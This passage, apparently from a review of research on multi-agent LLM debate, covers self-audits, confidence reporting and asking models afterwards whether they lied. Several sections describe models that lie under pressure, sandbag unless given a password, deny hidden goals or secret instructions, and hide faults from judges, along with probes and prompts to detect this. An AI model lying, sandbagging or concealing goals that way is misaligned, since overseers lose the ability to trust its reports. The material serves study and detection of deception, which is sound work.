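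The advantage of a fresh copy is less clear when the task is to find specific errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review the pieces.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy, given only the text | 27% | 32% |
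| Fresh copy, also given the original instructions | 22% | 27% |
| Same conversation, first review | 28% | 26% |
| Same conversation, second review | 23% | 21% |

On a score that combines the two columns, the fresh copy did clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, although the language of the reviews also differed between those two conditions. It also scored higher than a first review, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The first version of the study reported the difference as significant, but Song withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records could not be confirmed as the model's own output. If a debater has already audited its claim, asking it to review the claim again in the same conversation is a poor use of another model call.

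### Blindness to one's own mistakes

A model that misses an error in its own answer may not know enough to recognise it, or may never start looking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. The blind spot is

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

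A model that corrected 80% of the users' errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%, so these models often failed to correct errors that they were capable of correcting. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Examples written by reasoning models contain many more corrections, so models trained on them should be less affected. A self-audit probably helps much as "Wait" does, by prompting the model to look for errors when it would not have done so on its own.

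These errors were planted, and models find their own natural mistakes much harder to recognise. When Tsui presented models with their own errors as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh copy of the debater has the same gaps in its knowledge, so a different model has a better chance of catching mistakes that come from those gaps.

A tester can check whether a debater is blind to faults in its own claims by giving the same false claims to the debater in its own conversation and to a fresh copy. If only the fresh copy names the fault in a claim, the conversation is making the fault harder for the debater to see, although in a competitive debate the debater may also be hiding it. If neither names the fault, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help much.

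### Generic caveats and trivial faults

Some self-audits produce a caveat that is true of almost any claim, right or wrong, such as "The result may not hold under unusual conditions." A debater that gives this caveat every time gives the judge no information, even if it also lowers its confidence a little each time.

A tester can check for generic caveats by shuffling the audits of several claims on the same subject and asking a reader to match each audit to its claim. If the reader does no better than chance, the caveats are generic.

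Trivial faults, such as the averaging function's slowness on very long lists, are harder to spot because they are specific and often real, and the judge may think the debater has been frank. The opening example in Kaddour and colleagues' paper follows this pattern. An ordinary reviewer gave a 92% chance of working to a login service patch that turned out to fail. A bug-hunting reviewer found concerns but called them minor, decided that they didn't affect the main use, and gave the patch 85%.

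When testers know why a claim is false, they should count how often the debater names that reason, as well as how often it names any fault. If it names some fault in 90% of false claims but names the one that makes the claim false in only 20%, its audits mostly distract the judge. The prompt can also include the question "If this fault is real, is your claim false?" If the debater answers no, the judge knows that the audit has not yet found a reason to reject the claim.

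### Invented faults in correct claims

A model that must criticise something will usually find a fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write summaries and to point out a flaw in a summary. The models had to produce a critique when asked, even if the summary was perfect. Some of the flaws that people found with the models' help were unimportant, and the researchers warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

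Their models could also answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether a summary contained any flaw. A tester can ask the same question first and request a fault only if the answer is yes, which is stricter than letting the debater answer that it found none.

If a debater names a fault in a true claim and a check finds no such fault, the debater has invented it. Invented faults may partly explain the low precision in Song's experiment, where between two-thirds and four-fifths of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error. But some of those findings may have been real errors that nobody planted, and others may have described a planted error in words that the matching program did not recognise.

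Asking for a fault does more damage if the model may then change its answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models' accuracy often fell after they tried, according to the summary by Kaddour and colleagues. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, as Song describes it, found no demonstrated success from prompting models to give themselves feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. If the claim stays fixed during the audit, an invented fault lowers the judge's trust in a correct claim but does not replace it with a wrong one.

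Self-criticism can make confidence reports worse even when the answer stays roughly the same. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reconsider the question, their reasoning and any gaps in it, then revise their answer and confidence. Over several rounds, calibration and discrimination got worse on factual questions but improved slightly in mathematics. On one set of factual questions, a single round raised the ECE of a small Qwen model from 0.195 to 0.238 and left its AUROC at 0.63. Repeated criticism also seemed to exaggerate each model's existing tendency, with a Llama model becoming steadily less confident and the Qwen model steadily more confident.

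That prompt asked for a general reassessment instead of a specific fault, and the models could not look anything up. In mathematics, a model can redo a step and see whether the result changes, but on a factual question, a model that misremembers a date has nothing to check its memory against. More criticism then mostly gives it more chances to argue itself into higher or lower confidence.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

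A model may also detect that an answer is bad but not identify what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by generating two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer was flawed. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person deciding whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model's judgement contains information that its critiques leave out.

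The first method did better on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and the second on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. They also noted that the yes-or-no judgement may instead rely on clues that are not faults, such as a writing style common among people whose summaries often contain mistakes.

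This is a good reason to ask for a confidence figure even when the debater names no fault. "I found none, and I am 55% sure" may be accurate if the model has detected a problem it can't describe. The judge should treat that answer differently from "I found none, and I am 95% sure" if earlier tests have shown that the debater's confidence is informative.

### Self-criticism in a cooperative debate

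In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) ran the only one of these experiments that put self-criticism into a debate. They found that models in cooperative debates often abandoned a correct answer for another model's confident but wrong one. Under their remedy, Reflect-Critique-Refine, each model says why its own answer could be wrong and points out a flaw in the reasoning of two other models. It may then change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning.

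They compared three-model debates using this prompt with debates using the original prompt from Du and colleagues. Across eight models, average accuracy rose by 1.9 points on school mathematics, about 3.5 on a harder version of the same problems, and 0.7 on science questions. Most of the gain on school mathematics came from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which improved by 9.3 points. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the eight, gained 0.7 points on the harder problems and lost 0.7 on the easier ones.

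The rate at which models adopted another model's wrong answer without new reasoning fell from 28% to 13% on the harder problems. The new rule forbids this kind of switch, so some of the drop may come from models adding a sentence of reasoning before they switch to the wrong answer.

The comparison was between whole prompts, so it can't show how much the self-criticism contributed. The self-criticism in the published prompts is also milder than the method's description suggests. Srivastava and colleagues told each model to analyse all the solutions, "including your own", identify any errors and give a revised answer. A model that believed its answer was correct could defend it without naming any way it might be wrong.

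The experiment measured accuracy and switching but not confidence, so it doesn't show whether the models criticized their own answers more harshly when those answers were wrong. In a competitive debate, a debater following the same instruction would also be giving its opponent arguments.

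## Asking afterwards whether an answer was honest

A self-audit may help a debater find a fault it has missed. If the debater already knows its claim is false, the difficulty is getting it to admit this. One approach is to ask it afterwards whether it told the truth. Models often give informative answers, especially when the question doesn't present the statement as their own, though a model that lied in its argument can also lie about the argument. The evidence comes from single models that lie because of a prompt or their training, not from judged debates.

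### Five settings in which Claude models lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, which was run at Anthropic. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone. By that definition, a debater is lying when it follows instructions to argue for an answer it believes is wrong.

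| Setting | Model | The lie | Evidence that the model knew better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (from the MASK benchmark) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | States a falsehood that suits a role, such as campaign worker | Gives the true answer in a separate conversation without the pressure |
| Implied harm | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Picks a wrong option when the user hints at a harmful purpose | Picks the right option when the question is neutral |
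| Password | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Gives wrong solutions to mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems at least 75% of the time with the password |
| Secret instruction | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Denies knowing about an encrypted instruction in the prompt | Follows such instructions, including new ones |
| Hidden goal | Claude Haiku 3.5 with extra training | Denies that it aims to please reward models | Sometimes reveals the goal when made to speak as someone other than the assistant |

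For the last setting, earlier researchers had trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks and not to disclose that it was doing so.

The case that the model knew its answers were false is weakest for the password and the hidden goal. Without the password, the model routinely gets these problems wrong, so it may believe its wrong solutions or be confused while writing them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that most models of this kind may be underperforming automatically, without any sense of saying something false. The hidden goal concerns the model's knowledge of itself, which is harder to verify than its knowledge of facts. A low score on the hidden goal could mean that the model conceals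 well or that it has little to reveal.

Wang and colleagues also argued more generally that the models must already have had the missing knowledge, because the honesty techniques made their answers more truthful without using any information about the test questions.

### Honesty prompts and honesty training

The researchers tried several prompts, which fall into four groups.

- A system prompt describes the assistant as completely honest and open about its intentions.
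- A system prompt announces an "honest-only" mode in which all text is truthful. The user's question carries a label for that mode, and the model's reply begins inside it. One version also starts the reply for the model with a sentence saying that it has found the true answer.
- The prompt opens with 128 example exchanges about whether the assistant has deceptive goals.
- The model speaks as someone else. It either writes the user's next message or plays an author who explains how they write the assistant's lines.

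They also trained the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. In some examples the assistant admitted that its instructions were deceptive, and in others that its previous answer had been dishonest. Training a model to confess raises separate questions about how to reward the confession, but here it serves as a comparison with prompting.

Before these interventions, the models answered honestly 27% of the time, averaged over the five settings. This average was low partly because the implied-harm setting was built only from questions on which the model had lied. Honesty training raised the average to 52%, and adding the honest-only prompt raised it to 65%. Training on computer code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so disrupting the habit of lying doesn't fully explain the gain.

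Prompting without training also helped, but less than training did. The 128 examples were the most effective prompt without training, but they combined less well with honesty training than other prompts did. The gap between prompting and training was especially large for the model with the hidden goal, which answered honestly 10% of the time with prompting and 36% with training. With both, honesty was near or above 80% in the pressure, implied-harm and secret-instruction settings.

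Someone who can only prompt a model can partly make up for the lack of honesty training by asking more than once. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being honest, the chance of at least one honest reply in four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A single reply from the trained model is honest about that often. In four of the five settings, Wang and colleagues found that four replies with the best prompt were more likely to include an honest one than a single reply after honesty training was to be honest.

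The tester still has to recognise the honest reply, and asking repeatedly also produces more false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model whether it had hidden behaviours that it had not been trained to have. It confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of being a false confession, four replies would have a 59% chance of including at least one. As with a list of faults, asking repeatedly works best when the tester can check what the model admits.

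### Models classifying their own statements

A tester can show a model a statement and ask whether it is true, instead of asking the model to be honest. Wang and colleagues pasted each conversation into a new prompt and asked the model for a score from 1 to 100 on whether the assistant had said anything factually inaccurate. The prompt didn't mention that the assistant was the same model. Averaged over the five settings, these scores separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training combined with an honesty prompt raised it only to 0.88.

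A figure of 0.82 is high for models with a reason to lie, three of which were given extra training to do so. That training taught them to give false answers in particular circumstances, but not to defend those answers everywhere. Wang and colleagues took the result as some evidence that consistent lying doesn't easily arise by default, but they had not tried to build a model that lies consistently. A developer who trained a debater to win both the argument and any questioning afterwards might produce such a model.

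A later classification also can't prove what the model believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to a related method, in which researchers ask a hard question and then an easier one to reveal the model's belief. The second answer shows what the model favours after reading the second question. Similarly, a model may recognise an error in a quoted solution that it missed while writing the solution. This matters less to a judge than to a tester who wants to know whether the debater concealed the error or overlooked it.

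### How much an admission should count

The password model shows how much false alarms can weaken an admission as evidence. After the model had answered a problem without the password, Wang and colleagues let it go on to write the user's next message. This imagined user called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones.

Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are wrong.

| | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Total |
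|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation calls the solution wrong | 23 | 28 | 51 |
| Continuation does not | 7 | 42 | 49 |

The chance that a solution is wrong rises from 30% to about 45% (23 out of 51) when the continuation calls it wrong, and falls to about 14% (7 out of 49) when it doesn't. A judge who rejected every solution the continuation criticised would still throw out more correct solutions than wrong ones. The absence of criticism is more useful here, because it cuts the risk of error by about half.

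The cause of the false alarms is uncertain. People often reply to a worked solution because they have found a mistake, so a model that imitates users may write complaints whether or not it doubts the solution.

A yes-or-no report with these two rates has an AUROC of 0.685, the average of 77% and 60%. When Wang and colleagues quoted the same model's solutions back to it and asked for a score, the AUROC was 0.87. The two tests may not have used identical solutions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that asking for a score works better. A score also lets the tester choose the cut-off. If false alarms do serious harm, the judge can act only on scores above 90.

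False alarms were less common on ordinary conversations. Most of the quoted-transcript classifiers flagged about 5% of answers to everyday requests, and some of the flagged answers did contain errors. The exceptions were the classifiers for the hidden-goal model and some of those for the secret-instruction model. A tester should therefore measure false alarms on the kind of claim the debate will involve.

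### Other kinds of lie

Researchers had deliberately created most of the lies in the Anthropic study. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for lies that researchers had not created. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about topics that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge.

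The researchers presented each answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Both models did nearly as well at this as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. Asking directly, "Did you make any factually inaccurate or biased statements in your last response?", gave worse results. The 32-billion-parameter model caught false answers but raised more false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so believing it would have been worse than ignoring it.

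Filling the prompt with 16 truthful exchanges made the answers more accurate, but so did filling it with unrelated chat, so the improvement had little to do with honesty. A long context may weaken the models' tendency to censor. Having the model write the user's next message worked surprisingly well in the Anthropic study but made these models less honest.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings. The models denied abilities they had, agreed with users' mistakes, played roles and gave false accounts of their reasoning. They then trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On types of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting without training. A much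 larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training.

The trained detectors seem to have learned the signs of each particular kind of lie. Training on false claims of being unable to draw pictures in text characters helped them detect similar claims about chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. If a tester tunes a debater's self-reports on mathematics questions, much of the improvement will probably disappear in a debate about history.

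One type of lie in this collection may be impossible to expose by questioning the model. Researchers gave models example questions with a star beside each correct answer, then put a star beside a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. A model can't admit what caused its choice if it has no access to that cause. A debater may likewise give a false account of why it favours a claim and sincerely report that the account is true.

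Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt requests with lies that training has built in. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. One of these models used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers asked the models "did you lie in the last message?" and applied a probe, a small classifier trained to detect lies, to their internal activity. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe's median score was 0.81 for prompted lies and 0.65 for trained ones. It scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same denials about gender, so training itself seems to have weakened the signal.

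A separate model that read each liar's private reasoning scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82. The test favored this model, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

More recent work suggests that asking the model can still reveal trained lies if the tester doesn't rely on the written reply. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested eight models that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the UK institute's study. They asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies, as in P(True):

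admission score = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

A model that would write "Yes" after both true and false denials may still give "No" a higher probability after the false ones. An admission score based on this probability had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of a newly designed probe. The improvement over the UK institute's results is smaller than it looks, because those results were given as balanced accuracy, which depends on choosing a cut-off in advance, whereas AUROC does not. The earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. The admission score needs the token probabilities, so a judge who sees only text can't use it.

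### Quoting the statement or asking a follow-up question

After a debate, the tester can either ask the debater "Did you say anything false?" in the next message or quote its argument in a new prompt. All three studies that compared these approaches favour quoting.

Some of the difference has other causes. In the censored-model study, the prompt that quoted the answer asked about evasion and the follow-up question didn't. This favoured quoting, because the researchers counted answers as untruthful partly for leaving out facts. Hopkins and colleagues found that "Did the AI in this conversation lie?" worked better than "Did you lie?". In their simplest comparison, however, the third-person version also let the model explain its answer and give a score, while the direct version allowed only one letter. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using two prompts that asked nearly the same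 question on the same scale, and quoting still did better.

Telling the model who wrote the statement probably matters less. Wang and colleagues got no better results when they told the model that the quoted assistant was another copy of itself. The exact wording of the follow-up question also seems to matter little. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on three versions of it, and the probes' median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 for questions about being honest or truthful. Which version did best varied from model to model.

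A prompt for a debate could read: "Below are a question and an argument for one answer. Does the argument contain a false statement? If so, quote it. Then give a score from 1 (certainly no false statement) to 100 (certainly at least one)." Nobody has tested this wording on debaters. The prompt should include any source text the debater had, because a copy of the model can't be used to check claims about a story without the text.

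A model asked afterwards whether an answer was honest should not see instructions that reveal the lie. Hopkins and colleagues included debates in which a system prompt told the model to lie and keep defending the lie under questioning. They point out that anyone who can read that prompt can easily detect the lie, so a high score would show only that the model had read the instructions.

### Inside or outside the debating role

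A follow-up question in the same conversation also leaves the debater's instructions in force. If those instructions forbid it to concede, the judge learns little from its denial that it was dishonest. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that models asked about their own lies avoid breaking character, which would explain why third-person questions work better.

The tester can stay in the conversation but end the role: "The debate is over and the judge has decided. You no longer need to defend your answer. Which of your statements do you believe are false?" This resembles the honest-only mode, which helped when the pressure to lie came from a prompt. The tester should send this message after the verdict, because before then it would be untrue and the debater might still gain from lying. Changing the instructions may not help much with a debater trained to win, given the hidden-goal model's 10%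 honesty.

Leaving the role can also lose information. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer users towards a fictional cloud provider only when the system prompt described them as business customers, and to deny having this goal. Their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials in that role, while flagging 2% of honest ones. When the prompt described the user as a free-tier customer, the probe caught only 2% of denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in the second role.

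What to ask outside the role therefore depends on what the debater might be hiding. A fresh copy of the model can judge facts about the world, such as whether a function crashes on an empty list, as well as the debater can. But the tester must also supply the debater's private reasoning for the copy to know whether the debater noticed the crash and decided not to mention it.

A question about false statements also misses faults that the debater hides by omission. In the averaging example, every statement in the argument is true. The tester needs to quote the full claim, that the function works for any list, and also ask, "What does this argument leave out that would show the claim to be false?"

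## Showing confidence to other debaters

In a cooperative debate, a debater's confidence can influence the other debaters as well as whoever reads the result. Cooperative debaters have less reason to bluff than the rivals who saw each other's bets in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, but they tend to agree too readily. Showing confidence can reduce this tendency if the model with better grounds for its answer also reports higher confidence. Otherwise, it can make the problem worse by giving the group another reason to follow a mistaken model.

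### The exchange step by step

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) describes ConfMAD, a system that adds expressions of confidence to the cooperative debate of Du and colleagues.

1. Each model answers the question alone and gives its reasons. The system obtains a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer.
2. A program recalibrates each figure using that model's record on questions with known answers, then puts both replies in a shared transcript.
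3. One model reads the transcript, including the other's confidence, and adds a new reply with its own confidence.
4. The other model reads the longer transcript and does the same.
5. After one more round of replies, the program takes the answer of the more confident model.

The prompt tells debaters to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION to these confidence scores" and to examine an answer more closely if its score is low.

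In one example, the question was which crops archaeologists had found at Yangshao sites in prehistoric China. GPT-4o-mini chose an option that included maize, with a confidence of 71. Llama 3.1 70B chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a confidence of 85, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas and reached Asia much later. GPT-4o-mini switched to the right answer, and the point about maize was a good reason to do so whatever the score. But in its last message, GPT-4o-mini justified the switch partly by its partner's "high confidence score of 92", although Llama's scores had been 85 and 84.

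### One right model against two wrong ones

Suppose three models answer a four-option multiple-choice question. Model A picks the right answer with 60% confidence, while models B and C pick the same wrong answer, each with 90% confidence. On earlier questions of this kind, A was right 75% of the time when it reported 60%, while B and C were right only 30% of the time when they reported 90%.

| What the debaters see | Weight of A's answer | Weight of B's and C's answer | Right answer's share |
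|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1 | 1 + 1 | 33% |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 + 0.90 | 25% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.75 | 0.30 + 0.30 | 56% |

Showing the stated confidence puts A in a worse position, because it sees two peers who disagree with it and also sound surer. A may switch to their answer and report 90% itself. The transcript would then end with all three models agreeing at 90%, and A's correct answer would appear only in the first round.

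Platt scaling normally doesn't change how a model's claims rank by confidence, but scaling each model separately can change which of two models is more confident. In a debate, recalibration can therefore help a group choose between answers as well as correct the average confidence.

Adding up confidence is only a rough way to combine answers. If the models make mistakes independently, and each wrong option is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives each model's answer a weight of

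3p / (1 − p)

where p is the recalibrated confidence, and multiplies the weights of models that agree. A's answer gets 9. B's and C's get about 1.3 each, or 1.7 together, so the right answer is about five times as likely as the wrong one. With the original figures, the wrong answer would appear 162 times as likely as the right one.

If B and C had instead been right half the time at this confidence, each would get a weight of 3, and the two answers would be equally likely, with a weight of 9 each. This calculation assumes that C's agreement with B is independent evidence. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if B and C are copies, A's answer is the better choice.

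Debaters read the numbers alongside the arguments instead of carrying out this arithmetic. They may ignore the numbers or give them too much weight, so only experiments can show whether displaying confidence helps.

### Accuracy with and without confidence

Lin and Hooi first looked at ordinary debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. On two benchmarks, when only one model started with the right answer, the pair ended up agreeing on it less than half the time.

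They then tested ConfMAD with GPT-4o-mini paired with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, all of which now have more capable successors. They measured confidence in two ways. One was to ask for a number from 0 to 100. The other used the probability P that the model gave to the n tokens of its final answer:

token confidence = P^(1/n)

Taking the nth root keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long.

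For calibration, they tried Platt scaling, histogram binning and temperature scaling. Histogram binning replaces each confidence figure with the share of correct answers among earlier claims in the same confidence range. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind the token probabilities by a fitted constant, so it can't be applied to stated confidence. They fitted all three on separate questions from the same benchmark.

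| Partner and task | No confidence | Stated, raw | Stated, Platt | Token, raw | Token, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hard arithmetic | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama, mixed reasoning | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Llama, exam questions | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama, competition mathematics | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4, hard arithmetic | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% | 74.7% |
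| Phi-4, mixed reasoning | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Phi-4, exam questions | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Phi-4, competition mathematics | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Average | 72.7% | 75.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 76.0% |

Showing debaters each other's raw stated confidence raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, and Platt scaling added another 1.2. Removing calibration did not consistently lower accuracy, and raw confidence did slightly better in competition mathematics with Llama. Histogram binning was the least reliable calibration method. When Phi-4 debated GPT-4o-mini on hard arithmetic, it reduced accuracy with stated confidence to 67.5%, below the result with no confidence shown. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% on that task, better than any of the pair's debates. In a smaller test with three models, showing confidence still helped, but by less.

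Most of the gain came from the debate itself. Averaged over both models and all eight rows of the table, the accuracy of the models' own final answers rose from 72.4% to 75.6% with Platt-scaled stated confidence, nearly as much as the whole system gained. Part of the system's gain could still come from how the program chose the final answer. With two models, any disagreement left after the debate is a tie. The version without confidence broke ties at random, while ConfMAD took the more confident model's answer, which could raise accuracy even if confidence had no effect on the debaters.

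It is less clear that the debaters improved by following informative confidence figures. In competition mathematics with Llama, the correct model had stated the higher raw confidence in only 42% of the initial disagreements where the two figures differed. Platt scaling raised this to 72%, yet final accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Lin and Hooi suggest the raw figures did little harm because they were often tied. The prompt may also have helped by making the debaters check doubtful answers, whatever the figures were. Shuffling the figures between answers would test this, since accuracy should fall if they matter.

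### Training models to state and use confidence

Even when a debater reports its confidence accurately, its peers may not give that number the right weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models both to report their own confidence accurately and to give their peers' confidence the right weight.

They started from a mathematical model in *Debate or Vote*, in which ordinary debate between copies of a language model doesn't change the expected chance of a right answer. Each debater keeps a count for every option, and its belief in an option is that option's share of the total. After each round, each debater adds one to an option's count for every debater that chose that option. The debaters' answers come from the same beliefs they are updating, so on average those beliefs don't change.

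Zhu and colleagues replace the added one with the confidence wⱼ of the debater j that gave the answer. If a debater has a count of a for the right option and a total count of S, its new belief in the right option is

(a + Σ wⱼ over right answers) / (S + Σ wⱼ over all answers)

The debaters' updates provably raise the expected belief in the right answer over the rounds if confident answers are more often right. The same updates lower it if confident answers are more often wrong.

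In the experiments, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B debated for five rounds and reported their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train them first to report higher confidence when they were right, then to revise their answers after reading their peers' answers and confidence. During the second stage, the models stopped discussing one another's reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", which encourages models to reply to their peers, though the replies may not be thoughtful.

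On a set of hard questions, training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Agreement between repeated answers still had a higher AUROC, about 0.85 for both models.

| Method | Qwen, average accuracy | Llama, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
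| Debate with trained confidence and varied starting answers | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Debate trained without the confidence reward, varied starting answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |

These are averages over six benchmarks. For the varied starting answers, the researchers sampled ten answers and began the debate with five chosen to differ as much as possible.

Trained confidence beat majority voting by a little over 1 point for Qwen and about 2.5 points for Llama. Llama's results ranged from a 0.1-point loss on everyday reasoning to a 6.2-point gain on graduate-level science. But the majority vote used the untrained models, so the comparison also includes any general benefit of training. Learning to state confidence raised accuracy on the hard questions by about 1 point before the models learned to use it in a debate. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because both are for trained models, and between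 them the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

### How confidence changes during debate

Zhu and colleagues' result depends on confidence tracking correctness, but without special training, confidence often barely does so. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), average stated confidence before the exchange was 99.45 for right answers and 97.20 for wrong ones, across 24,500 answers to difficult exam questions, so a debater can infer little from a peer's 97. Debaters that later changed their answers had started out almost as confident as those that didn't.

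Discussion may do little to make debaters' confidence a better guide to whether they are right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and an expert in the field, check whether a set of evidence supported a claim. They answered separately in the first round, then read one another's arguments and answered again. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness.

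The exchange made confidence slightly more informative, raising AUROC from 0.535 to 0.606. But answers with confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. All three debaters had read the same evidence, and their second-round arguments mostly repeated their earlier ones, so they had little new reason to become more or less sure.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes in 7,300 task runs with open-weight models, in which debaters saw their peers' answers, explanations and confidence. Average confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89.3 when the group's final answer was wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93.1 when it was right.

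Some of that difference arises because right groups had less room to rise. Judging from the figures, they started at about 87.6, while wrong groups started at about 78.9. The more serious problem is that the gap between right and wrong groups shrank from almost 9 points to less than 4, which makes a wrong answer harder to spot from the final confidence alone than from the first.

In this study, correct minority answers also lost more often (13.5% of debates) than they prevailed (5.8%). The gap was wider with seven debaters (17.7% and 2.5%) than with three (11.4% and 7.9%). Pitre and colleagues advise against using stated confidence alone to decide which debater to trust or when to stop a debate.

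Their study doesn't show how much of the rise came from seeing other debaters' confidence, since models might also become surer when they revise an answer alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared the accuracy of debating and revising alone, using teams of ten copies of a small model (seven or eight billion parameters). In debate, each copy saw its peers' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence. Copies that revised alone were at least as accurate, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

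Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested the effect of visible confidence more directly by hiding or showing it while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Their models solved logic puzzles about characters who tell the truth, lie or do either. Showing confidence gave only limited gains. The models' ability and the team's diversity mattered more.

Differences between debaters may explain why confident errors don't always spread. The two debaters in *CRAwDAD* were different reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from that of a better argument. When a model changed its answer, it often became much more confident in the new one. Even so, debate raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0%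 to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. It also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Two copies of one model would have been more likely to share those errors.

### Confidence in different roles

A confidence measure can also work better for one role than another. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, studied debates about how to score student essays. A Constructor argued for a range of scores, and an Auditor looked for weaknesses in its argument. Both were GPT-4o-mini. The researchers calculated each debater's confidence from the token probabilities of everything it wrote, because neither debater stated its confidence.

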